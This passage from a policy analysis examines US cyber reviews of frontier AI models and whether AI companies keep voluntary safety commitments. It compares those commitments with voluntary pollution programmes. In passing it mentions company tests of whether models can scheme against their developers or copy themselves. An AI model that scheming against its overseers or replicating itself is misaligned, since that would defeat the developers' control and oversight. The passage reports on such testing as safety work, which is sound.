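Some secrecy about cyber tests is easy to defend. A published benchmark would guide attackers and let a developer train a model to score just below the threshold. Naming the trusted partners might show a foreign intelligence service which companies to break into if it wanted an unreleased model.

These reasons apply much less to the procedure itself, such as who decides, how long it takes and whether a developer can object. The order makes the same distinction, calling the benchmarking process classified but not the framework. Protect Democracy did not ask for the benchmark or the threshold. Tech Policy Press has suggested that officials could keep their red-teaming tests classified but publish a simpler screen, based on computing power or capability, so that developers would know whether to expect a review. In a letter on 9 September, the advocacy group Americans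 for Responsible Innovation and others asked the president to publish the framework, but accepted that there could be good reasons to withhold some portions (ARI, 2026).

The government answers in the lawsuit that it cannot separate any releasable part from the rest. That is a surprising claim about all seven pages of a procedure that officials have already explained to several competing companies, though it could be true of a page that states the threshold.

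### What a developer would lose by declining

Suppose a developer has finished a closed model that is excellent at hacking and decides not to submit it. Under the executive order, the developer faces no fine or ban, but it would not learn whether the NSA considers the model covered and would get no official help in choosing early users. Mondaq suggests that two less formal consequences, closer national security scrutiny and damage to the company's reputation, could make participation close to compulsory in practice.

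The serious risk is that the Commerce Department will send another letter. The June letter took effect immediately, and the department did not have to find that Anthropic had broken a law. The order would not prevent the department from treating a company that had declined a review the same way. Officials would also know less about that company's model and might be more nervous about it.

Yet taking part doesn't guarantee protection, as Anthropic's case shows, and it can delay a model longer than a suspension would. Anthropic lost 19 days and OpenAI about 12, while a full review could last 30 days before trusted partners received the model. Developers still have reason to take part, because a suspension after release cuts off customers who have built products on the model, and developers can't know in advance how long it will last. Two leading developers were reportedly preparing to sell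 shares to the public, which would give them particular reason to avoid that uncertainty.

The pressure also varies between developers, and is strongest for an American company with a closed model and many foreign users or employees. A developer whose model fell clearly below the cyber threshold would have little to fear, and a Chinese company that had already published its weights could not recall them even if Washington ordered it to. The Congressional Research Service warned in July that a voluntary system would have gaps if major developers declined to join. A credible threat of export controls narrows those gaps by making participation less voluntary.

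### Whether a developer could go to court

A developer that declined testing would have nothing to challenge, since the order imposes no penalty. It could sue once officials pressured it or ordered it to comply.

An informal request is harder to challenge than a formal requirement. A company that agrees to delay a release has usually given up its best chance to object, and it may not want to offend officials who will review its next model. Courts sometimes examine whether compliance was really voluntary. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island commission sent book distributors lists of titles it considered objectionable and reminded them that it could recommend prosecutions. The state argued that the notices were only advice. The Supreme Court found that distributors had not complied by free choice and held the practice unconstitutional. An AI developer that relied on this case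 would need evidence of a threat. It would also have to persuade a court that releasing a model is a form of speech, which is unsettled.

An export control letter is a formal act, so it is easier to identify and challenge. But the Export Control Reform Act exempts decisions made under it from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, the statute that companies normally use to challenge federal agencies. A developer would have to argue that the department had exceeded the powers Congress gave it or violated the Constitution, and judges are often reluctant to second-guess the executive on national security.

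Anthropic complied with the June letter and does not appear to have sued over it, but one of its customers, Legion LegalTech, sued in Washington on 23 June. Legion, which makes litigation software and has employees in Canada, argued that the department had exceeded its authority and that Fable and its outputs were "informational materials", a category that Congress has protected from some economic sanctions.

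The department lifted the controls a week later, and no court appears to have decided whether they were lawful. Courts generally dismiss a case as moot when the disputed order is gone, but they can continue if the government is likely to repeat what it did. Legion could reply that Lutnick had expressly kept the option of reimposing the controls. Legion's founder has also supported the records lawsuit, in *Declaration of Arthur E. Rothrock* (Rothrock, 2026).

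Another dispute shows that a developer may be willing to sue. In late February and early March, Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, ordered federal agencies to stop using its products and barred defence contractors from doing business with it. Anthropic sued. In the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the judge described the record that officials had submitted to justify their actions as "slim".

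That ruling came roughly six months after the designation. Leading developers release new models every few weeks or months, so a company that sued over a delayed launch might win only after it had replaced the model.

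## Do companies keep the promises they make to governments?

AI companies have promised governments that they will test their models for dangerous abilities, protect them from theft and publish what they find. They have usually kept the promises that require little effort, such as joining a forum or describing what a model can do. They have been less reliable about publishing safety tests, and several that promised to stop work on a model if it proved too dangerous have since rewritten that promise.

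### The White House commitments

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made voluntary commitments to the White House in July 2023. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. Each promised to:

- test models through internal and external red teaming
- share information about risks with governments and other companies
- protect the weights of unreleased models
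- reward outsiders who report weaknesses
- help people recognise AI-generated sound and images
- report publicly on what models can do, their limits and their safety tests
- research risks to society
- support work on major problems such as climate change and cancer

The companies intended to follow these commitments until regulations on the same issues came into force. In 2025, President Trump revoked the Biden administration's executive order on AI, but nobody cancelled the commitments.

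Ee and O'Brien noted in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* (2023) that the commitments did not explain how red-teaming results should affect a decision to release a model. A company could therefore find a serious danger, release the model anyway and still keep its promise to test.

### Thirty indicators and 480 scores

To check whether companies had kept these promises, Wang and colleagues divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, taken from the commitments' wording. These include whether a company does internal red teaming and whether it reports its safety evaluations. A company earned a point if documents it had published by 31 December 2024 showed that it met the indicator. The researchers did not use leaks, news reports or outside analysis. For indicators about a particular model, they looked at the company's flagship.

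Two of the researchers independently scored all 16 companies on all 30 indicators. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores (75.6%) and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors.

The average company scored 53.3%. OpenAI came top with 83.3%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 76.7%. Apple came last with 13.3%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The average varied widely between commitments, as a table in the longer version by Wang and colleagues shows:

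| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Help people recognise AI-generated content | 92% |
| Report publicly on models | 64% |
| Research risks to society | 55% |
| Share information | 53% |
| Red teaming | 35% |
| Support work on major problems | 35% |
| Reward outsiders who report weaknesses | 34% |
| Protect model weights | 23% |

The top score is less impressive than it looks, because companies that make no sound or image models automatically received full marks on some indicators. Anthropic gained four points this way, on four indicators. Excluding those indicators would lower its overall score from 24 out of 30 (80%) to 20 out of 26 (77%).

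The figure for protecting weights is also uncertain, since the study gives both 17% and 22.9%. The figures differ because the text lists Palantir among 11 companies with no points for this commitment, but the table in the longer version gives it all three points. Either way, at least ten of the 16 companies published nothing that earned a point for protecting their weights. The overall average also varies between versions of the study, which put it at 52%, 53% or 54%.

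The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69.0%, against 44.6% for the eight that signed in September. The extra two months probably don't explain such a large gap, because both groups had more than 15 months before the cut-off. The researchers suspect that the commitments suited the first group's existing business better. Inflection signed in July but scored only 36.7%. The six highest scorers all belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for leading developers, and averaged 74.4%.

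These scores describe what companies did after signing. They don't show whether signing caused it.

### One company's score on one commitment

Three indicators cover the protection of model weights, and Wang and colleagues gave Anthropic two points out of three:

- **Secure storage: 1.** Anthropic described measures such as controls that require two people to approve an action.
- **A programme to detect insider threats: 1.** Its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's frontier AI framework, indicated that it had one.
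- **Access only for staff who need it: 0.** The policy discussed tools for managing access but did not specifically state that Anthropic restricted access to the weights.

Anthropic's score was therefore 2 ÷ 3, or 66.7%, the same as OpenAI's and Microsoft's. One more sentence in the policy could have raised it to 100% without any change in security. A company with careless staff and a well-written policy could also score highly, because the researchers did not inspect any company's computers.

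A company that scored zero may still have protected its weights. Companies have good reason to keep some security measures secret, and most of the commitments did not include a promise to publish proof.

That defence does not work for public reporting, because the companies promised to publish. All 16 reported what their models could do, which also helps to sell them. Only five (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) earned the point for reporting safety evaluations. The commitment let companies withhold details that would be irresponsible to publish, but they could still have named the subjects they tested. The other 11 companies' zeros on this point are much better evidence of broken promises than the zeros for security.

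### How vague wording affects the scores

The companies promised "generally" to protect children and empower their trust and safety teams, without saying how. Wang and colleagues gave Meta the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-protection organisations, though they noted that encryption on Meta's platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. They were stricter about safety teams, and only Google and Inflection earned that point. Other researchers could reasonably have scored these promises differently and produced a noticeably different ranking.

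Vague wording also helps companies that do the minimum. In Transformer's 2024 article *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, the independent researcher Zach Stein-Perlman examined the companies' "bug bounties", which pay outsiders to report flaws. Programmes at Google, Microsoft and Meta excluded important problems such as jailbreaks, but he thought they technically met the commitment. He judged that OpenAI's programme did not, because it excluded problems with the company's models. Wang and colleagues later gave OpenAI full marks for the same commitment, using evidence up to the end of 2024.

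Stein-Perlman also found no sign that Microsoft or Meta tested whether their models could copy themselves, a risk named in the commitments. Meta replied that it tested for autonomous hacking, which could be an early step towards self-replication. That may be a sensible test, but Meta had promised to test for self-replication itself.

Information sharing is even harder to check. All 16 companies got a point for joining a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute, but only Anthropic and OpenAI got one for sharing non-public information with the government, through their testing agreements. The Frontier Model Forum announced in February 2026 that its members had exchanged information about threats and dangerous capabilities. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) points out that the Forum did not specify which companies had shared information or what kinds of incident were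 involved.

Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments state what would count as proof, be tailored to each company's business, and require regular public reports. They praise a web page on which Anthropic lists each of its commitments beside the actions it has taken. Critics can use such a page to dispute specific claims, even if the company judges its own record generously.

### The Seoul commitments and their deadline

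The Frontier AI Safety Commitments of May 2024 are easier to check, because they called for a particular document by a particular date. Sixteen companies made them at a summit in Seoul. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* sets out what they promised:

- to publish a frontier AI framework explaining how they would measure severe risks
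- to describe when such risks would be "deemed intolerable" and how they would stay below those thresholds
- to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep the risks below them

The frameworks were due before the next summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025. Each company could choose its own thresholds, with advice from governments "as appropriate". Four more companies later made the same commitments, bringing the total to 20.

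METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, gives the position in December 2025:

| What the company had published | First 16 signatories | Later signatories |
|---|---|---|
| A framework for severe risks | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI, xAI | Magic, Nvidia |
| A different kind of document | IBM, Samsung | None |
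| No framework | Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) | 01.AI, MiniMax |

Anthropic and OpenAI already had frameworks when they signed, so they were partly promising to continue what they were doing. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published theirs in February 2025, shortly before the summit or as it opened. xAI had only a draft by the deadline. It planned to finish the framework within three months but missed that date too, and published the final version in August 2025.

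The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog nonprofit, graded the first 16 signatories just after the deadline and found that ten had failed to fulfil at least one part of the promise. The ten included Meta and xAI, although both had published a document. Anthropic received the highest grade, a B−, and six companies received an F. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the United Nations agency for digital technologies, summarises the same assessment as showing that six companies fully complied, four partly complied and six fell short.

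According to the Future of Life Institute, Mistral and Z.ai had still not published frameworks in June 2026, nearly 16 months after the deadline. Mistral has signed the EU's code of practice, under which providers of systemic-risk models send a framework to the AI Office. It may therefore have an unpublished framework, but at Seoul it promised to publish one.

Four major developers also promised the British government, at the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, that the UK's institute could test their models before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* cites a Politico report from April 2024, before the Seoul summit, that three of them had not yet provided that access. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, told Politico that companies could not satisfy separate testers in every country and that Meta's main relationship was with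 the American institute. That explains why a company might prefer one tester, but it would have applied equally when the developers made the agreement.

### What the frameworks commit companies to do

A company can meet the deadline with a framework that promises very little. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compares the 12 published frameworks with risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The team, from the nonprofit SaferAI, scored each framework on 65 weighted criteria and published a quotation, its reasoning and a suggested improvement for each of the 780 scores.

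Anthropic scored highest, with 34%, and Cohere lowest, with 8%. The median was 18%. A company that copied the best practice on each criterion from any of the 12 frameworks would score 54%, three times the median.

| Part of the framework | Median score | Score from copying the best practices |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
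| Governance (who decides and who checks) | 20% | 75% |

The gap is widest in governance, where companies could borrow the most from other industries. Seven of the 12 frameworks scored zero on internal audits, and most did not mention an executive responsible for risk.

A company can score low without having broken a promise, because no company promised at Seoul to meet the standards of the nuclear industry. The study also assesses what companies wrote, and their actual practices may be better or worse. The researchers accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field.

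Defining intolerable risk was central to what the companies agreed to in Seoul, yet every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Many thresholds relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a way to measure them. If a threshold has no measurable condition, outsiders cannot tell when a company has crossed it, so they have almost no way to see whether the company has broken its promise not to release a model that exceeds the threshold.

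### Do companies carry out and report the tests?

In the *AI Safety Index* of July 2026, seven independent experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using public documents and company surveys up to 3 June. The Future of Life Institute averaged their letter grades for six areas on a scale from 0 to 4.3. Anthropic scored 2.66, OpenAI 2.28 and Google DeepMind 2.01. No company received more than a C+ overall, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

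The institute campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, so its choice of indicators deserves scrutiny. For example, one indicator is whether a company endorsed a 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, which no company had promised any government to do. The area called "risk assessment" is closer to the White House and Seoul commitments:

| Company | Grade for risk assessment |
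|---|---|
| Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind | C+ |
| Meta | D+ |
| xAI | D− |
| Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral, Z.ai | F |

The leading three companies documented tests for dangerous capabilities and used outside testers. Reviewers praised OpenAI for testing a broad range of risks, and Anthropic for testing whether models could conduct AI research or scheme against their developers.

Even among these companies, none had run a trial with human participants to measure how much its current flagship model would help someone cause harm. Almost none had an independent reviewer check its own evaluations, and some paid their outside testers. OpenAI disclosed that external testers had finished checking its model for dangers only "after some period of broad internal use".

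The institute also described the Seoul frameworks of Anthropic and Meta as substantially implemented, and those of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI as still in progress. Anthropic's rating came from its own survey response, so these labels are not proof that a safeguard works.

### The G7 reports and transparency scores

In 2023, the G7, a group of seven large democracies, agreed on a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI through its Hiroshima Process. In February 2025, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) launched a voluntary framework for companies to report how they apply the code. Companies answer a questionnaire covering seven areas, including risk assessment, security and incident management, and the OECD publishes the answers in full.

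The Future of Life Institute found that three of the nine companies in its index, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, had filed substantive reports. Meta, xAI and Mistral had not, although all three are based in G7 countries. The other three companies are Chinese. An OECD analysis in September 2025 covered reports from 20 organisations, some of which are not frontier developers.

The questionnaire makes companies easier to compare, because they all answer the same questions. But each company describes its own conduct, so a completed report proves only that the company was willing to answer. Companies that expect to look bad can decline to take part.

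The Foundation Model Transparency Index, begun at Stanford University, tests disclosure more directly. It scores developers on 100 yes-or-no indicators about how they built a model, what it can do and how people use it. The index inspired Wang and colleagues' method, and Rishi Bommasani worked on both.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies out of 100 on how much they disclose about their AI models. The average score rose from 37 in October 2023 to 58 in May 2024, then fell to 40 in December 2025. IBM scored 95 in the latest edition, while xAI and the image company Midjourney scored 14. The fall does not measure how much any one company changed, because the researchers had changed some indicators and added companies such as DeepSeek and xAI. The index also covers much that companies never promised to disclose, including details of their training data, and a high score does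 not mean that a company kept a particular promise. IBM disclosed more about its models than its competitors did, but never published the framework for severe risks expected after the Seoul summit.

### Reports that arrived late

Several leading developers have released a model before publishing the report on its safety tests:

| Model | Released | Safety report | Developer's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
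| OpenAI's deep research | 2 February 2025 | 25 February 2025 | The early release went only to subscribers of its most expensive plan |
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | Short report on 16 April, longer one later that month | The first release was "experimental" |
| OpenAI's GPT-4.1 | 14 April 2025 | No separate report | It was "not a frontier model" |
| xAI's Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | August 2025 | An adviser said the company had run dangerous-capability tests, but it gave no public reason for the delay |

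Google's case drew the most criticism. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians signed a letter accusing Google of breaking the Seoul commitments. The company replied that it was keeping them and that Gemini 2.5 had gone through rigorous safety checks. Google may have run every test on time and still failed to inform the public when it mattered, because people could use the model for three weeks before they could read even the short report.

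Whether these delays broke a promise depends on terms that the commitments did not define. The White House commitments covered "significant" public releases of models more powerful than "the current industry frontier". Google could argue that an experiment was not a significant release, though anyone with a paid subscription could use it. OpenAI's defence of GPT-4.1 depends on the word "current". The model outperformed GPT-4, which the 2023 text named as an example of the frontier, but it was not OpenAI's most capable model in 2025. xAI never made the White House commitments, but it promised at Seoul to be open about how it applied its safeguards.

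Late reports can also hide how rushed the tests were. Transformer cites a *Washington Post* report that in 2024 OpenAI squeezed its internal tests of GPT-4o into one week. An employee told the newspaper that staff had planned the launch party before they knew whether the model was safe. OpenAI acknowledged that the launch had been stressful but denied cutting corners. The White House commitments set no minimum time for testing, so a one-week test did not clearly break them.

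California's SB 53 now requires this kind of reporting from large developers. A developer that reported late, as happened in 2025, could be fined if the model met the law's definition. Calling a public release experimental would not by itself exempt the developer.

### Promises that companies rewrote

In the Seoul commitments, companies promised not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they could not control, which was the promise that mattered most in an emergency. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, welcomed it at the time as a commitment to halt dangerous models until companies could make them safe. By July 2026, the Future of Life Institute had concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned earlier promises to pause unilaterally.

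In April 2025, OpenAI revised its framework to allow itself to relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to first confirm that the risks had changed, announce any adjustment, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the competitor's. OpenAI also stopped tracking persuasion as a severe risk under the framework, saying it would address political manipulation through its usage rules and other policies.

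**Google DeepMind** added a similar condition in 2025. Its use of the safeguards may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones. It argued that one company's precautions benefit society much less if other developers don't take them too.

Anthropic had promised to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. Version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from February 2026, replaced this promise with a more conditional commitment that takes competitors into account. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace of development, and the careful ones could no longer do useful safety research on the most advanced models.

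The companies reasonably argue that if one developer pauses for six months and its competitors release equally dangerous models in that time, the public may be no safer. But the promise in the UK government's announcement contained no exception for what competitors do, and the companies knew in 2024 that they had competitors. Such an exception would also make the pledge least protective when competition is most intense.

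A company can change its framework without retreating from its promises. When OpenAI signed the Seoul commitments, its vice president of global affairs, Anna Makanju, praised their emphasis on "refining approaches alongside the science". Google DeepMind has since extended its framework to cover manipulation, models that act against their developers' intentions, and risks from internal use, and Anthropic has added commitments to outside review. The recent versions often cover more risks and describe more procedures, but they also leave the companies freer to continue when those procedures reveal a danger.

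To judge a revision, outsiders need to know what changed and why. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened their commitments without a clear justification, and they recommend that companies publish a log of changes with the reasons for each. SB 53 now requires large developers to publicly justify material changes to their frameworks, but it does not prevent them from weakening those frameworks.

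In mid-2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development. The Future of Life Institute notes that both would want several leading companies, including Chinese ones, to stop at the same time under terms that everyone could verify. Neither company committed to going first, or defined what would trigger a pause or who would decide when it ended. Whether either would keep such a promise is therefore still untested.

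### The main studies compared

| Study | What it measures | What it found |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Public evidence that 16 companies kept their White House commitments by the end of 2024 | Average 53%, from 13% for Apple to 83% for OpenAI |
| The Midas Project | Whether the first 16 Seoul signatories met each part of their promise by February 2025 | Ten missed at least one part; the top grade was B− |
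| METR | Which of 20 Seoul signatories had published a framework by December 2025 | Twelve had |
| Stelling and colleagues | How 12 frameworks compare with risk management in other high-risk industries | Median 18%, from 8% to 34% |
| Foundation Model Transparency Index | How much developers disclose, on 100 indicators | Average of 58 in 2024 and 40 in 2025, with some changes to the indicators and companies |
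| Future of Life Institute | Experts' view of nine companies' safety practices in mid-2026 | No overall grade above C+; three companies failed |
| Future of Life Institute, on G7 reporting | Which of the same nine companies had filed a report | Three of the six based in G7 countries had |

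## Do voluntary programmes change what companies do?

A company can keep a promise without changing what it does. Suppose a developer was already testing whether its models could help people make biological weapons when it promised the White House that it would run such tests. Its later tests would show that it kept the promise, but not that the promise had an effect. Measuring the effect would require comparing what the company did with what it would have done without the promise, which nobody can observe.

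Wang and colleagues scored only companies that had signed the White House commitments, so they could not compare signatories with other companies. They want signatories to clarify in their public reports whether they changed their conduct at all. Companies might not answer candidly, and some might not know.

Environmental policy offers better evidence. American companies have joined hundreds of voluntary schemes to cut pollution, and US law requires many factories to report their toxic emissions whether or not their owners have joined one. Researchers can therefore compare members with non-members without relying on what members choose to publish.

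### How signatories can look better when signing changed nothing

Suppose a government asks 20 AI developers to sign a pledge to follow ten good safety practices. Ten of the developers have large safety teams and already follow eight of the practices. The other ten have small teams and follow four. Eight of the developers with large teams sign, because they would have to change little. Two of those with small teams also sign.

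| | Large team (8 practices each) | Small team (4 practices each) | Average number of practices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | 8 companies | 2 companies | 7.2 |
| Did not sign | 2 companies | 8 companies | 4.8 |

The signatories follow 2.4 more practices on average, although no company has changed anything. Researchers call this problem "selection". In this example, they can remove it by comparing companies with teams of the same size, but in real life they may not know which differences between companies matter.

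Comparing signatories before and after they sign can also mislead. Suppose customers start to demand more testing and every company adds one practice over the next year. Signatories rise from 7.2 practices to 8.2, which could be mistaken for an effect of the programme, but the other companies also rise, from 4.8 to 5.8. Subtracting the other companies' change from the signatories' change, a method called difference-in-differences, correctly shows that the programme had zero effect.

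The method can still fail if companies expect regulation. If legislators threaten to pass a law unless testing improves, all 20 companies may improve their testing to prevent it. The method would again show no effect from the pledge, and it would not detect the effect of the threat. It would also fail to detect a benefit of the pledge if companies that had not signed copied those that had.

Companies that join a voluntary programme may have better or worse records than those that don't. The scientific panel (STAP) that advises the Global Environment Facility, an international fund, warns in *Environmental Certification and the GEF* (2020) that certification programmes attract a disproportionate number of businesses that already use good practices. But a company with a poor record also has a reason to join, because membership can improve its image.

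### Responsible Care: more pollution, fewer accidents?

The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme resembles the frontier AI frameworks in several ways. The industry's main American trade association created it in 1989, after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the industry's reputation. Members had to adopt six codes containing more than 100 management practices, but each company set its own pollution targets. Each company also assessed its own progress every year and sent the association a report signed by the company's chief executive.

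During its first decade, the programme did not require outside checks of these reports, and the association expelled no members for poor performance. A board member described the association's approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Antitrust law was part of the reason for this leniency, since it often limits how far competitors can agree to punish one another.

King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, followed 3,606 chemical facilities from 1987 to 1996, using emissions data that companies had to report by law. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then compared each facility's emissions with what they would expect for its size and branch of the industry.

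Companies that polluted more than their peers were more likely to join the programme. The industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period, so a typical member could truthfully have reported large reductions. But members improved no faster than non-members, and in some calculations they improved more slowly. When King and Lenox compared each facility with itself over time, the difference between the groups was no longer statistically significant. Their results are stronger evidence that the programme failed to speed up improvement than that it slowed improvement down.

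They also found that non-members began to improve faster after 1990, while members continued at their old pace. One explanation they suggest is that Responsible Care drew public attention to the companies outside it. In that case the programme did some good, but comparing members with non-members would make it look worse.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, dealt with selection more directly, using data on 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. They looked for reasons to join that had nothing to do with the plant they were studying. Their earlier draft gives the example of Dow Chemical. If local pressure forces Dow to clean up a plant in New Jersey, joining the programme becomes cheaper or more attractive for Dow. Its Louisiana plant then becomes part of the programme too, although that plant faced no pressure. Economists call this kind of outside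 reason an instrument. This one works only if what Dow learns in New Jersey does not make it much cheaper to cut pollution in Louisiana.

With this method, they estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants outside the programme. Pollution at all the plants was falling by about 4% a year, so the increase would cancel almost four years of the average decline. The draft used a smaller sample and found in several calculations that pollution per employee rose by 7–9%, against 15.1% for a similar measure in the published article. The estimated harm therefore depends on the data and method, but neither version found that members cut pollution more than non-members on average.

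The same economists found a large safety benefit in Finger and Gamper-Rabindran's *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (2013). Membership reduced accidents by 2.99 a year per 100 plants, or 69.3%. When they instead matched members with similar non-members, the reduction was only 0.66. Even the smaller reduction would save about $180 million a year.

The difference may arise partly because an explosion destroys the company's own plant and injures its own workers, while much of the harm from pollution falls on other people. A programme that spreads good advice may be enough when companies already want to solve a problem. Most of the flaws that AI developers fixed after government tests were of a kind they already wanted to fix.

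The industry later strengthened the programme. Terry Yosie of the American Chemistry Council (the trade association's name by then) defended it in the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), citing a modernised management system and a security programme with outside verification. From 2005, every member needed certification from an independent auditor.

Two studies found no clear benefit from outside certification, which suggests that a lack of checks was not the main problem. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) found that certification had no discernible effect on emissions at 821 plants between 1996 and 2010. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic) found no statistically significant effect on accidents at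 1,136 facilities. The auditors certified how a company managed its responsibilities, and a company can have an excellent management system without ambitious targets.

### The 33/50 programme: one target, opposite findings

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) launched the 33/50 programme in 1991. It asked companies to help cut national releases of 17 toxic chemicals from 1988 levels by 33% by 1992 and 50% by 1995. About 1,300 companies joined. They received publicity and certificates, but did not have to set their own targets and faced no penalty for dropping out.

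The EPA announced that the country had reached the 50% target in 1994, a year early. That did not show that the programme had worked, because the EPA counted reductions from 1988, three years before the programme began, and an international treaty was already phasing out two of the chemicals for damaging the ozone layer.

Economists have since disagreed about how much of the fall the programme caused. *Is Voluntary Pollution Abatement in the Absence of a Carrot or Stick Effective?* (Vidovic and Khanna, 2011) studied 2,034 facilities whose parent companies had all joined. Some of the facilities had also made their own commitment to the EPA. A facility's commitment was not associated with a decline in its emissions, and the reductions seemed to have other causes.

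Bi and Khanna (2012) also used facility-level data in *Reassessment of the Impact of the EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program* but reached the opposite conclusion. Releases fell significantly faster at participating facilities than at others. The effect looked weaker when they counted all of a company's facilities as participants, as some earlier researchers had done.

Part of the disagreement may come from which plants the studies compare. According to Vidovic and Khanna, an earlier version of Bi and Khanna's study also included plants whose parent companies had never joined. Suppose a company joins and orders all its plants to cut emissions by 30%, but only one plant writes to the EPA. Comparing the company's plants with each other would show no effect, even though joining caused the cuts, whereas comparing them with other companies' plants would show the cuts. But the effect measured that way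 might also include changes the company would have made anyway.

AI researchers face the same choice. They can compare signatories with each other, which hides any effect that all signatories share, or compare signatories with other developers, which reintroduces the selection problem.

### When companies expect a law

Metal-finishing companies faced a voluntary programme and a threat of regulation at about the same time. In 1995 the EPA proposed limits on the industry's wastewater. At the end of 1997 it launched the Strategic Goals Program, which offered free technical help to companies that promised, for example, to halve their water use by 2002. The EPA proposed stricter limits in 2001, then exempted metal finishers in 2003 because the rule would have closed half of the independent workshops.

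*Evaluating the role of EPA policy levers* (Brouhle, Griffiths and Wolverton, 2009) compared 65 facilities in the programme with 134 outside it. Over the whole period, joining led to little or no additional reduction in emissions, but members made more progress than non-members in the programme's later years, so an early evaluation could have missed a benefit. The threat of regulation was associated with significant reductions in both groups.

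The study's link between the threat and the cuts is indirect, because it measured air emissions while the proposed rule concerned wastewater. But if the link is real, companies changed their conduct because of a rule they never had to obey. Someone who looked only at the programme's members would have attributed the cuts to their promises.

### NIST's Cybersecurity Framework

The closest precedent for NIST's guidance on AI is its voluntary Cybersecurity Framework of 2014. The research firm Gartner estimated that 30% of American organisations used the framework by 2015, but that can include very different levels of use because each organisation decides which parts apply to it.

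The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, tried for years to establish how widely companies had adopted the voluntary Cybersecurity Framework published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Nine federal agencies were responsible for working with 16 sectors of critical infrastructure, such as energy, banking and water. In February 2020, GAO reported that two of these agencies had a method for determining adoption, two more had begun to develop one, and the other five had none. Two years later, agencies had determined the extent of adoption in only three of the 16 sectors.

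GAO also spoke to 12 organisations that used the framework, and they described improvements in their security. But the agencies were not collecting evidence of improvements across whole sectors. After eight years, the auditors could show that the government had promoted the framework, but not how many companies followed it or how many attacks it had prevented.

In May 2017, President Trump ordered federal agencies to use the framework and to report on how they managed cyber risk. A year later, the White House budget office published the results for 96 agencies and rated the programmes of 71 of them (74%) "at risk" or "high risk".

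The order therefore helped the government see its weaknesses more clearly, but there is less evidence that it fixed them. For the 2020 financial year, inspectors general judged the security programmes of only seven of 23 large civilian agencies to be effective. Agencies already had to report on security under an older law, and no similar group of agencies was outside the order, so nobody can say how they would have done without the order.

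The same could happen with NIST's AI guidelines. If nobody defines in advance what counts as following the benchmark guideline, officials could still be unable to measure its use years after the final version appears.

### The EU's disinformation code

The EU's code on disinformation began in 2018 as a voluntary agreement with companies including Facebook, Google and Twitter. The European Commission assessed the code two years later and found that companies applied it inconsistently. The Commission also had difficulty judging the code's effect because there were no shared definitions and indicators. A stronger version in June 2022 contained 44 commitments and 128 specific measures.

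The Digital Services Act then gave the code more legal weight. The Act requires very large platforms to assess and reduce risks to society, including to elections, and allows fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover. In February 2025 the Commission and national regulators recognised the code as a code of conduct under the Act, effective from 1 July 2025. Companies can still decline to sign, but if a very large platform signs, an independent auditor must check every year whether it keeps its commitments.

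Some platforms cut back their commitments before the change took effect. Democracy Reporting International, a nonprofit in Berlin, found in early 2025 that large platforms had dropped nearly a third of the measures they had signed up to in 2022. Support for fact-checking fell especially sharply. Google told the Commission that it would not build fact-checks into its search results or YouTube's rankings.

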